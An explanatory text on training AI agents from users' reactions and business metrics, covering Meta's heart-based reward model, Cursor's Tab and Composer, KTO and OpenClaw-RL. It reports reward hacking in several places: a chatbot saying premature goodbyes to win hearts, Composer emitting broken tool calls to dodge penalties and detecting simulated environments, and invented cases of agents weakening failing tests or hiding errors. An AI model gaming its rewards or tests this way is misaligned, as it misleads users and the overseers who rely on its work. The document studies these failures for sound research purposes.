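In March 2026, Intercom introduced Fin Apex, a customer support model trained with reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes, VentureBeat reported. The training data came from de-identified logs of Fin's conversations, according to Doyle's *AI model training and fine-tuning* (2025). Fin Apex resolved 73.1% of customers' issues, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, one large gaming client's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight. This is a before-and-after comparison, so a change in what players asked about could explain part of the increase.

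A two-point gain is hard to interpret when a customer's silence counts as success. For the next version, Apex 2.0, Intercom reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions. Confirmed resolutions are better evidence because the customer has to write something positive. But "Ok thanks" can be a polite way of giving up, as Kongsilp's simulated shoppers showed.

GitHub uses telemetry to help decide which versions of a model to release, but not as a training reward. Its Copilot assistant includes a small custom model that suggests a programmer's next edit. GitHub first trained it on finished code changes, but the model tended not to edit unfinished code, so the company recorded volunteers' editing sessions and trained it on those instead. It then used reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model grading the suggestions. In A/B tests, GitHub measured how often the model showed a suggestion and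 how often developers accepted or hid one.

| Release in 2025, compared with the previous model | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

The last column multiplies the first two changes, assuming that the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that developers accept. In May and November the acceptance rate rose sharply, but developers accepted no more suggestions. This may still be an improvement, because developers had complained about too many suggestions, and the new models interrupted them less for about the same number of useful edits. But a model could also raise its acceptance rate by offering only trivial edits, so readers need to consider the rate together with the number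 and value of the edits.

A 2023 experiment by Chai Research, whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, shows how much the choice of metric matters. Irvine and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether the user would continue the conversation, whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, or both. Without retraining the chatbot, they had it write several replies each time, usually four, and used the reward model to pick one. They compared each method with a chatbot that had no reward model, using separate groups of new users over 30 days.

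| Event the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is unlikely to be chance. A company that used conversation length to predict retention would have picked the wrong reward model. Retention measures only whether people came back. Some may have enjoyed the chatbot and others may have become dependent on it, but the study did not examine why people returned.

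### Whose interest the metric records

Despite their faults, business metrics are useful because they reflect consequences that a rating can miss, such as the second ticket a customer opens when a promised refund doesn't arrive. They also cover every customer and cost little, because the company already collects them for its accounts.

Business metrics can also show that a test was misleading. Before its main trial, T-Tech compared two candidate models, one of which had learned to follow the templates that human staff used. A judge calibrated against people's preferences chose the template-trained model's answers in 74.2% of the comparisons that were not ties. On live traffic, however, that model closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, while the other closed 84.4%. The live figure was the better guide here, since experts also found critical errors in 2.8% of the template-trained model's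 conversations and 0.9% of the other's.

The main objection to business metrics is that they record what the company gains, which may come at the user's expense. Sierra's clients may pay for each cancellation its agent prevents. The agent could do this by solving the problem that made the customer want to leave, which benefits both sides, or by making cancelling so tiring that the customer pays for another month. The company records a success either way, and a model trained on that outcome would receive the same reward.

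The interests of a vendor and its client can diverge too. Intercom also sells Fin as a sales agent, and charges $9.99 for each prospect that Fin classifies as qualified under the client's criteria and $0.99 for each one it classifies as unqualified. A version of Fin that applied the criteria more loosely would earn Intercom more and send the client's sales staff more people who never buy. The client could detect this by tracking how many of the qualified prospects become customers.

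## Training a reward model on user ratings

Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two replies to the same request. A user of a live product normally sees only one reply and either rates it or doesn't, so a company that wants to predict users' ratings has to train its reward model differently.

### Why single ratings do not fit the usual method

In the usual method, an annotator reads two replies to one request and picks the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and training minimises

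L = −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here r₁ is the score of the reply the annotator picked. The loss is 0.31 if that reply scores 2 and the other scores 1, and 1.31 if the scores are swapped. Meta trained the reward model for its ad texts on pairs the same way.

Both replies answer the same request, so the topic and the customer's mood affect both, and the subtraction largely cancels their influence. Single ratings keep that influence because there is no second score to subtract. For example, if customers give a thumbs-up to 3% of replies about deliveries but only 0.5% of refused refunds, a reward model could predict these ratings fairly well just by recognising the topic, without learning what makes one refusal better than another.

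### Predicting the rating

The simplest solution is a classifier, a model that reads the conversation and the reply and estimates the probability *p* that the user will give, say, a thumbs-up. The label *s* is 1 if the user gave one and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the *cross-entropy loss*:

L = −[s · log p + (1 − s) · log(1 − p)]

If the user gave a thumbs-up, the loss is 0.22 when the classifier predicted 80% and 2.30 when it predicted 10%. The company can then calculate *p* for any new reply and use it as the reward.

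In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single labelled replies instead of pairs. They took a public dataset of annotators' comparisons, kept one randomly chosen reply from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these replies was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than a reward model trained on the pairs, but the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

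Real traffic is harder to learn from than this test. Every request in the test was equally likely to get a 1 or a 0, so the classifier could not predict the rating from the topic. The annotators also rated every reply, whereas most users rate nothing. A classifier trained with missing ratings counted as 0 learns that most good replies are bad.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, address the problem of silence by training two predictors together. One estimates the probability *p* that the user likes the reply, and the other the probability *t* that the user would react to a reply they like, for instance by copying it. A reply that draws no reaction then counts as partly good, with the weight

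p · (1 − t) / (1 − p · t)

If *p* is 60% and *t* is 10%, a reply without a reaction counts as 57% good instead of 0%. On three public datasets with simulated reactions, scoring silence this way instead of as 0 raised the share of variation in the true ratings that the reward model explained from 12% to 31%, 15% to 52%, and 55% to 79%.

The proof that this method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. But the log records only how often users react, which is the product of *p* and *t*. A 6% reaction rate fits the numbers above, but it also fits a reply that 12% of users like, if half of those users react. As with weighting ratings to correct for who leaves them, the company needs outside evidence to tell these cases apart. In the simulations, at least 10% of good replies drew a reaction, a far higher rate than most chatbots are likely to get.

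### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

A company can also train the agent on good and bad examples without a separate reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, call their method *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization*, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For a reply *y* to a request *x*, the method first calculates how much more likely the reply has become since training began:

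r = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

As before, π is the model being trained and π₀ is the starting model. The loss is

L = λ_D · [1 − σ(β · (r − z₀))] for a good reply

L = λ_U · [1 − σ(β · (z₀ − r))] for a bad reply

Training therefore raises *r* for good replies and lowers it for bad ones. The reference point z₀ is the current model's KL divergence from the starting model, which is the average of *r* over the current model's own replies. If a crude change makes good replies more likely but moves the model far from the starting model, z₀ rises too and the loss barely improves. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing each request with a reply to a different request in the same batch.

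β sets how quickly the loss levels off as *r* moves away from z₀, with 0.1 as the usual choice. Once it has levelled off, an example has almost no effect on the model. If a customer accidentally gives a thumbs-up to a reply that the model has already learned to avoid, KTO mostly ignores it. It may also ignore a correct example that is hard to learn.

λ_D and λ_U are the weights on good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the good examples carry between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. The invented agent with 9,200 thumbs-up and 3,900 thumbs-down would need a λ_U between about 1.6 and 2.4 if λ_D is 1.

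One experiment used KTO to train Mistral-7B on only one reply per request, which cut the data by 72%. A judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a model trained on full pairs of replies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that also needs no separate reward model. The margins of error are nearly 4 points each, so this is evidence that KTO can work without pairs but not that it is better than DPO. With a different model, KTO still matched DPO after 90% of the good examples were discarded.

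All these labels came from research datasets, not from people using a product. KTO needs examples marked as bad, so a company that records only positive reactions would have to decide how to treat replies that got no reaction. KTO also learns only from labelled replies, while a classifier can score the new replies an agent writes as it changes. Researchers have since used KTO to test whether models learn to manipulate the people who rate them.

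### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta used a classifier as their reward model. They wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to whether people kept using the Meta AI chatbot. They chose *Love Reactions*, which users give by holding a finger on a message and selecting a heart.

They compared each user's reactions on the first day with whether the user was still active between days 8 and 14, adjusting for how much the user did on the first day.

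| Rise of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with | Change in the odds of staying |
|---|---|
| A heart | +8% |
| A thumbs-up | +5% |
| A thumbs-down | −7% |

For a user with a 40% chance of staying, 8% higher odds mean a chance of about 42%. This correlation does not show that earning more hearts makes users stay, because a user who already likes the chatbot may both give hearts and come back. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, so a rise of 10 percentage points is a hundred times the normal rate.

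The training set contained one million examples, each with up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply and a label for whether the reply got a heart. The team raised the share of replies with hearts to 10%, because at the natural rate a million examples would include only about 1,000 of them. This inflates the predicted probabilities but should largely preserve the ranking of replies. To build the classifier, the team took a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and replaced its usual output layer with one that gives a single probability.

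On later conversations, the classifier scored a reply with a heart higher than one without in 85% of comparisons. The two replies usually came from different conversations, though, so part of this accuracy may come from recognising cheerful conversations.

In a check closer to the intended use, the team had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 requests, then compared each version's average score with the change in how often users gave it hearts in a live A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end would make the score useful for predicting which version will get more hearts. None of these versions had been trained directly to get hearts, so the team could not tell from this check what would happen once one was trained that way.

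### Combining hearts with helpfulness and safety

Meta then trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters using this score and the scores from two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, that had learned from annotators' comparisons. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

Each reward model scored replies to its own set of requests. The safety model's requests, for example, were designed to provoke harmful answers, while the heart model's came from real users. For each request, the chatbot wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score, with a KL penalty to limit the change. Replies in the heart set were therefore not directly rewarded for being helpful. Only the KL penalty and training on the other two sets limited how far the heart scores could change the chatbot's replies.

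Meta randomly assigned users to the three resulting versions, each of which answered at least a million requests.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is statistically clear, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%. The interval for the smaller gain is just under 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the calculation treats every request as independent even though one user can send many.

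The 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, the earlier correlation implies that this increase would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues do not report whether retention changed.

The percentages for helpfulness are also hard to interpret, because a score learned from comparisons has no natural zero and only differences between scores are meaningful. The average score fell from 1.53 for the baseline to 1.46 for the less heart-trained version and 1.28 for the most heart-trained one. If every reply had lost the same amount, annotators would be expected to prefer the baseline's reply about 52% of the time against the less heart-trained version and about 56% of the time against the most heart-trained one. The most heart-trained version did become less helpful, but by less than "16%" suggests.

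### Where the farewells came from

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The classifier learned this association, and training made the chatbot say goodbye more often, even when the user wasn't finished. When the heart reward had a weight of 0.3, the chatbot answered one user's repeated gibberish by saying goodbye every time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, since a question keeps the conversation going.

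This is reward hacking, because a farewell in the middle of a conversation raises the predicted chance of a heart without helping the user. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, but farewells nearly tripled at the lower weight too, and follow-up questions fell by about the same amount at both weights. A support agent that stopped asking follow-up questions would no longer ask customers for the order number it needs.

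The word "bye" explains little of the rise in hearts, however. At the higher weight, about 2% more of the replies contained it. If those replies still drew twice the average number of hearts, they would have raised the total by about 2%, but the total rose by 28%. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone. The replies had more exclamation marks and scored higher on a separate measure of positive sentiment, while their average length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

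Some users may well have enjoyed the warmer tone, so reward hacking may not explain all the extra hearts. The live test cannot separate the two causes because it counts a heart for a comforting reply the same as one for a premature goodbye.

### What the heart score could not measure

Meta's classifier was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, even though users often gave hearts to answers they believed were correct. Users can give a heart to both a true promise of a refund and a false one, so the classifier would receive the same text and label for both.

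The classifier also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. Filtering these examples from the training data helped only slightly, so the team relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias, which it did only partly. The chatbot broke safety rules in 11.4% of test cases without the heart reward, and in 12.8% and 12.7% with it.

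Han and colleagues propose rewarding a reply for its predicted hearts only if its helpfulness score is high. Adding the scores together, with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on hearts, would reward predicted hearts even when helpfulness is low.

| Reply to "My headphones arrived broken" | Helpfulness | Hearts | Weighted sum | Hearts, if helpfulness is at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So sorry! Sending love, bye!" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0 |
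| "Sorry about that. What is your order number?" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.3 |

The sum favours the farewell because its high heart score makes up for its low helpfulness score. The proposed rule would prevent this, but would still allow a goodbye when the customer has finished, provided the helpfulness model scores it highly.

Meta did not test this proposal. It would probably reduce premature farewells, but it depends on the helpfulness model, which also reads only the text. A friendly, detailed but false promise could therefore still pass the threshold.

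### Why another Meta team stopped short of direct training

A year later, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) described how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team also trained classifiers on hearts, thumbs and whether the user continued the conversation, but concluded that they were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

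| What users do | What the classifier learns |
|---|---|
| Skip early clarifying questions and react to the final answer | To favour long answers over clarifying questions |
| React at the end, when people exchange thanks and good wishes | To favour flattery |
| React at different rates in, say, romantic role-play and image requests | To recognise the kind of conversation |
| React to how the conversation has gone so far | To score the earlier mood instead of the latest reply |

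The first two help explain the lost questions and extra farewells in the 2025 experiment. The other two are to be expected when a model learns from single ratings without a second reply for comparison.

The team therefore gave users' reactions a smaller role. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons of pairs of replies. Predictions of whether the user would continue or give a thumbs-up only helped rank candidate replies, and the model then learned to imitate the best ones. The team dropped hearts from this step because the other two predictions were more reliable.

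Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased use of the product in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used it and 19.4% in how much active users used it. These results don't establish that giving reactions a smaller role caused the gains, because each version also changed the data and other parts of training.

Using annotators' comparisons did not prevent over-optimisation either. A reward model trained on user traffic scored one version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but activity among the new version's users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

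Reward models based on annotators' comparisons also go out of date. One model picked the preferred reply 72.5% of the time on data from September 2024, but only 57.2% of the time on the next month's batch. Retraining it with the new data brought its accuracy back to 72.1%. A classifier trained on users' reactions may need similar updates, because both the chatbot and its users change.

### Reward models trained on follow-up messages

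Peng and colleagues trained their reward model on what WildChat users wrote next, not on emojis. A language model sorted these messages into four grades, from rejection (1) to clear satisfaction (4), and left out unclear ones. The reward model then learned three probabilities for each reply, namely that its grade would be above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is

R = 1 + P(grade > 1) + P(grade > 2) + P(grade > 3)

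If the probabilities are 90%, 60% and 10%, the reward is 2.6. This keeps the order of the grades without assuming they are equally far apart. A plain classifier would treat a user who corrects one detail the same as one who rejects the whole answer.

Grading replies by the user's follow-up message probably also protects against Meta's problem with farewells. The last reply in a conversation has no follow-up, so it gets no grade from this signal. A relevant follow-up question counts as a good sign, so the reward model should be less likely to favour replies that end the conversation. However, the model learns little from users who give up without replying.

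The version with 8 billion parameters picked the right answer 69.7% of the time on a difficult test, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. The wrong answers in this test often have the more attractive style, so the result suggests that users' written corrections carry information about accuracy that hearts do not. On RewardBench, a broader test, the new model scored 86.0% and the best conventional one 95.1%. Training on the same amount of data from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

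In Meta's live test, training on a binary classifier's predictions of hearts produced more hearts. This contradicts Peng and colleagues, who argue that such a classifier cannot rank replies and so cannot serve as a reward model. The stronger objection is that the classifier ranks replies by how likely they are to earn a heart, which only partly reflects how good they are.

A reward model trained on old conversations can still be useful, provided it scores what the current agent writes. Peng and colleagues gained an average of 4.5 benchmark points when their reward model scored new replies that their Llama model wrote throughout training. The gain was 0.5 points when the reward model only chose among replies written before training began.

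Labels from one group of users may not cover another group's habits. Kongsilp trained the first version of a model that reads users' reactions mainly on 39,775 of these graded messages. On similar messages it had not seen, the model correctly judged whether the reaction was positive or negative 94% of the time. This high accuracy concealed an error. The model too mistook polite thanks for approval, with more than 90% confidence, because the graded messages included few examples of polite disappointment.

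The word-by-word method of Kleine Buening and colleagues needs no reward model, so the agent has no separate score to exploit. But the method does not guarantee improvement on every task. Their smallest model's score rose from 37.9 to 46.1 for general helpfulness but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult maths and coding requests.

Users also reveal their preferences through how they move the mouse and where they look. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and tracked their gaze by webcam as they read a model's replies. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. The workers had agreed to be recorded, but many customers would probably refuse to let a shop track their eyes. Mouse movements would be easier to collect, but a long pause over a paragraph can mean either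 interest or confusion.

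## Training directly on live use

If users react to almost everything an agent does, the company can use their reactions as the reward. Cursor does this with Tab, the feature of its code editor that predicts a programmer's next edit. When reactions are too rare or come too late to train on directly, the company needs a reward model.

### When Cursor Tab should suggest an edit

Tab makes a prediction every time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If it shows the prediction, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key or ignore it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

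Bad suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes even a perfect model could not predict what they will do next. In 2022 GitHub's Copilot used a separate filter to decide when to show a suggestion. The filter was a small statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the filter's score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when not to make a suggestion.

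In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Tab gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The company can set any other threshold *c* by using a reward of 1 − *c* for an acceptance and −*c* for a rejection. The threshold determines how many rejections cancel out one acceptance, which is three at 25%.

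This version gives the same reward for completing a word as for writing twenty correct lines. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more edits.

### The policy gradient

Tab's average reward depends on which situations occur, how likely the model is to take each action in them, and what each action earns:

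J(θ) = Σ P(s) · π(a | s) · R(s, a)

The sum covers all situations *s* and actions *a*, and θ is the model's weights. Training changes only π, the model's probabilities. A small change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm, so the direction that raises the average reward fastest is

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s) · R(s, a)]

This is the average of Lambert's product from earlier, which here is the direction that makes an action more likely multiplied by the action's reward. Cursor can estimate this average from its logs without knowing why programmers accept or reject suggestions.

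When Tab shows nothing, the reward is 0, so those examples do not change the weights. Tab learns to make fewer suggestions only because training makes rejected suggestions less likely, which leaves more probability for showing nothing.

The formula also treats the situations as fixed, although an accepted suggestion changes the code the programmer works on next. Tab still gets its reward for an accepted suggestion that leads the programmer into a dead end ten minutes later.

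The formula averages over the current model's actions, so the method needs on-policy data. Suppose in some situation the model suggests deleting a line 60% of the time and renaming a variable 40% of the time, and an update changes these rates to 20% and 80%. Records collected before the update would still give deletion a weight of 60%, so they would produce the wrong update for the new model. In September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect the data for the next update.

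### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The table uses an illustrative acceptance rate of 30% for the old model.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
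| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |
| Total reward under the simplified rule | 50 | 106 |

The reward more than doubles, almost entirely because programmers see fewer suggestions they don't want. GitHub achieved a similar benefit with its own edit suggestions in May 2025. But Jain gives no margins of error and does not say whether Cursor assigned the two models to users at random.

A month later, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) described an open-source reproduction of the same loop. Its editor plug-in records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or does not press Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer reads a long suggestion for 12 seconds before accepting it, the plug-in has already recorded a rejection.

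The reproduction also shows why live training is noisier than training in simulation. Many developers train a model by having it answer the same request several times and comparing the answers, as in the earlier example of four refund runs. A programmer sees only one suggestion for each request, so it can't be compared with others. RLinf therefore used each reward on its own and limited the size of each update to keep the noise from ruining the model.

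RLinf did not have enough users to test its training loop on real reactions, so a language model scored the code suggestions from 0 to 10. Training raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 scored by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The same kind of judge supplied both the training signal and the test score, so the small model may have learned to produce what the judge scores highly more than it learned to write better code.

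### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's model for longer tasks, in which an agent reads and edits files and runs commands. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding sessions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe an additional stage of training on live use. They argue that Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer quite well but can't simulate the programmer's behavior as well.

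Another reason to train on real sessions is that a model may behave differently in a simulation. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model sometimes detects that it is in a fake environment and tries tricks to get a higher reward. Cassano does not say how often this happens.

One cycle of live training has six steps:

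1. The editor records how users respond to Composer's work.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from sessions with the current version.
3. Its software turns the users' responses into rewards.
4. Training updates all the model's weights.
5. The new version runs through a set of tests, including CursorBench, to check that it has not become much worse at anything.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and starts again.

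Cursor's update cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day, and nearly all the data comes from the version it is updating. The rewards are still noisy, and each update needs a large batch of sessions.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test among people who let the editor choose their model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
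| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no baseline rates, user counts or margins of error, but chance is probably not the main problem. If 80% of edits normally stay in the code, a relative rise of 2.28% means about 1.8 more edits per 100. A test with about 7,500 independent edits in each group would usually detect that difference, and Cursor has far more traffic. It is less clear whether the changes mean Composer wrote better code, because Cursor also trains on users' responses and the measures may overlap with the reward.

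### How Composer avoided penalties

Composer learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. One was to write tool calls in an invalid format on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model avoided the negative reward.

The policy gradient suggests how a model could learn to make broken calls even though training never used those examples. On a hard task, most valid attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, so the alternatives become more likely, including broken calls. Cursor had thrown away the records of those calls, so nothing made them less likely again. On an easy task, valid attempts usually succeed and training reinforces them, which would explain why the broken calls appeared mainly on hard tasks.

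Tab's reward works in much the same way, but Cursor wants Tab to make no suggestion when a suggestion would probably be wrong. A broken call from Composer, however, doesn't help a user who has asked it to fix a bug. Cursor solved the problem by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples.

Composer's other trick, learned in training, was to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, so it isn't penalised for code it doesn't write. Some of these questions were useful, because an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. Tab's reward favours making a suggestion over staying silent once the chance of acceptance passes 25%. Composer's reward had no such threshold, so the model kept asking more questions and the share of replies with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the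 reward to stabilise the rate of edits, but it has not published the new formula.

Meta's heart reward had the opposite effect, because a question delayed the heart there, whereas it protected Composer from a penalty.

Asking more questions could also improve all three measures in the A/B test. A question takes less time than an edit, the remaining edits would be easier and more likely to stay in the code, and a user who answers a question is not necessarily dissatisfied. There is no evidence that this produced the published results. But Cursor does not report how often each version edited the code during the test, which readers would need to know to interpret the results.

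### Which tricks users can expose

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat, because every part of the system that collects and scores data can contain a mistake to exploit. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempt at cheating becomes a "bug report" that helps Cursor improve its training.

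This is plausible when a trick quickly gets in the user's way. A programmer who asks for a fix and receives a fourth question will probably complain. Programmers can also run the code, which makes them better judges than someone asking a chatbot for advice about a quarrel. Yet Cursor found the excessive questions through monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues do not say how Cursor found the broken calls. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but it doesn't help here, because the reward failed to capture what users want in both cases.

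Users are much less likely to expose a trick whose harm appears later or somewhere they don't look. These are invented examples:

| What the agent does | What the programmer sees | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hides an error message instead of fixing its cause | The program stops crashing | A check for errors that the code ignores |
| Weakens a test that its code fails | All tests pass | Running the original tests |
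| Leaves out a permission check | The feature works | A security review |
| Copies old code instead of reusing it | The feature works | A measure of duplicate code over several months |

In all four cases the programmer would probably keep the edit and not complain. Training that rewards kept edits would reinforce the trick.

Cursor's experience with simulated training also suggests that finding such tricks requires inspecting what the agent did. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature missing from a program. In one case it found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the deleted function's signature, which specifies the function's inputs and output. In another it decompiled Java files to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor discovered these methods with monitoring agents. A user would have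 seen only a working feature, and might well have approved of the method.

Other unwanted behaviours are easier to see. While training Composer 2 in simulation, Cursor noticed that the model had started leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, and that at another point it used none of its tools except the command line. Cursor occasionally adds a reward or penalty to correct such behaviour. Users would probably have complained about the comments eventually, but monitoring can catch them before a release.

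Live users are therefore a useful extra check, but a company that relies on them learns about a trick only after it has affected someone's work. A five-hour cycle lets the company release a correction sooner, but a new trick can also reach users within hours unless the tests in step five catch it.

### Turning the next message into a lesson

A user's reply to a conversational agent can explain what went wrong, so it can tell developers more than a press of Tab. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that trains an agent on these replies while people use it. They built it for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer. Separate programs answer requests, judge the answers and update the model, so nobody has to wait for training to finish.

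Suppose a user asks for the total of last month's expenses, the agent guesses, and the user replies, "You should have checked the file first." The system uses this reply in two ways. First, another language model, the judge, reads the answer and the reply several times and votes +1, 0 or −1 each time. The majority vote becomes the reward. The judge can also score an action by its result, such as an error message or a passed test.

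A reward of −1 makes the whole answer less likely but does not show which part was wrong. So the judge also checks whether the reply contains a useful correction and, if it does, writes a short hint, such as "open the file before giving a total". As at Keeta, the model then learns from a teacher, which is called *distillation*. The teacher is a copy of the model that is also given the correction, in this case the hint.

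At each point in the answer, the system takes the four words the model considered most likely and compares their probabilities with and without the hint. Kleine Buening and colleagues made a similar comparison using the user's own message. If the hint makes "Let" more likely as the first word, as in "Let me open the file", training makes it more likely too. In the experiments with personal assistants, the system limited the difference for each word so that no single word could change the model too much.

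A poor hint can make training unstable if it leads the teacher to give high probability to words that the learning model would almost never use. The judge therefore writes several hints, and the system picks the one that produces the most overlap between the teacher's most likely words and the learning model's.

### What the OpenClaw-RL experiments tested

Wang and colleagues tested the system on simulated users. A 32-billion-parameter language model played a student who did not want homework to look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The assistant was a 4-billion-parameter model, and the tasks were school maths problems. The simulated users did not state their preferences in their first message. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the assistant's first answer met the user's preference three times in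 a row.

| Average number of sessions needed | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Written memory (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Written memory (Cognee) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining rewards and hints worked better than either alone. Learning from hints alone was slow, probably because many replies contain no correction. With a larger assistant, hints helped only when the system chose them by overlap, which took about 12.5 sessions, compared with 15.8 for rewards alone. Choosing hints at random took 16.1.

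The case for changing the weights is weaker for a single user. Training a separate model for each user was no faster on average than keeping written notes. For the student it was slower, taking 19.2 sessions compared with 13.4 for Mem0. Notes are also easier to inspect and delete, although they make every request longer.

The simulated preferences were much simpler than those of real people. The teaching assistant rejected any grading shorter than 100 tokens, and the teacher looked for phrases such as "well done!". A model could satisfy both without grading accurately. The three users also gave different kinds of tasks, so one model could please all of them. Real users of a shared model may want opposite things from the same request, and the experiments do not show what would happen in that case.

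### One reward for hours of work

Tab gets a reaction within seconds of each suggestion, whereas a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before the user sees the result. In Composer 2's main training, every token in a run receives the same final reward, including those in the summaries that the model writes to keep track of long tasks. A successful run therefore rewards good summaries, but it also rewards any mistakes the model made along the way.

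The shared reward can correct such mistakes only very slowly. For example, calling a tool that doesn't exist might lower an agent's chance of success from 50% to 49%, because the agent usually notices the error and recovers. A company would then need about 39,000 runs with the mistake and as many without it to detect the difference reliably from final outcomes alone.

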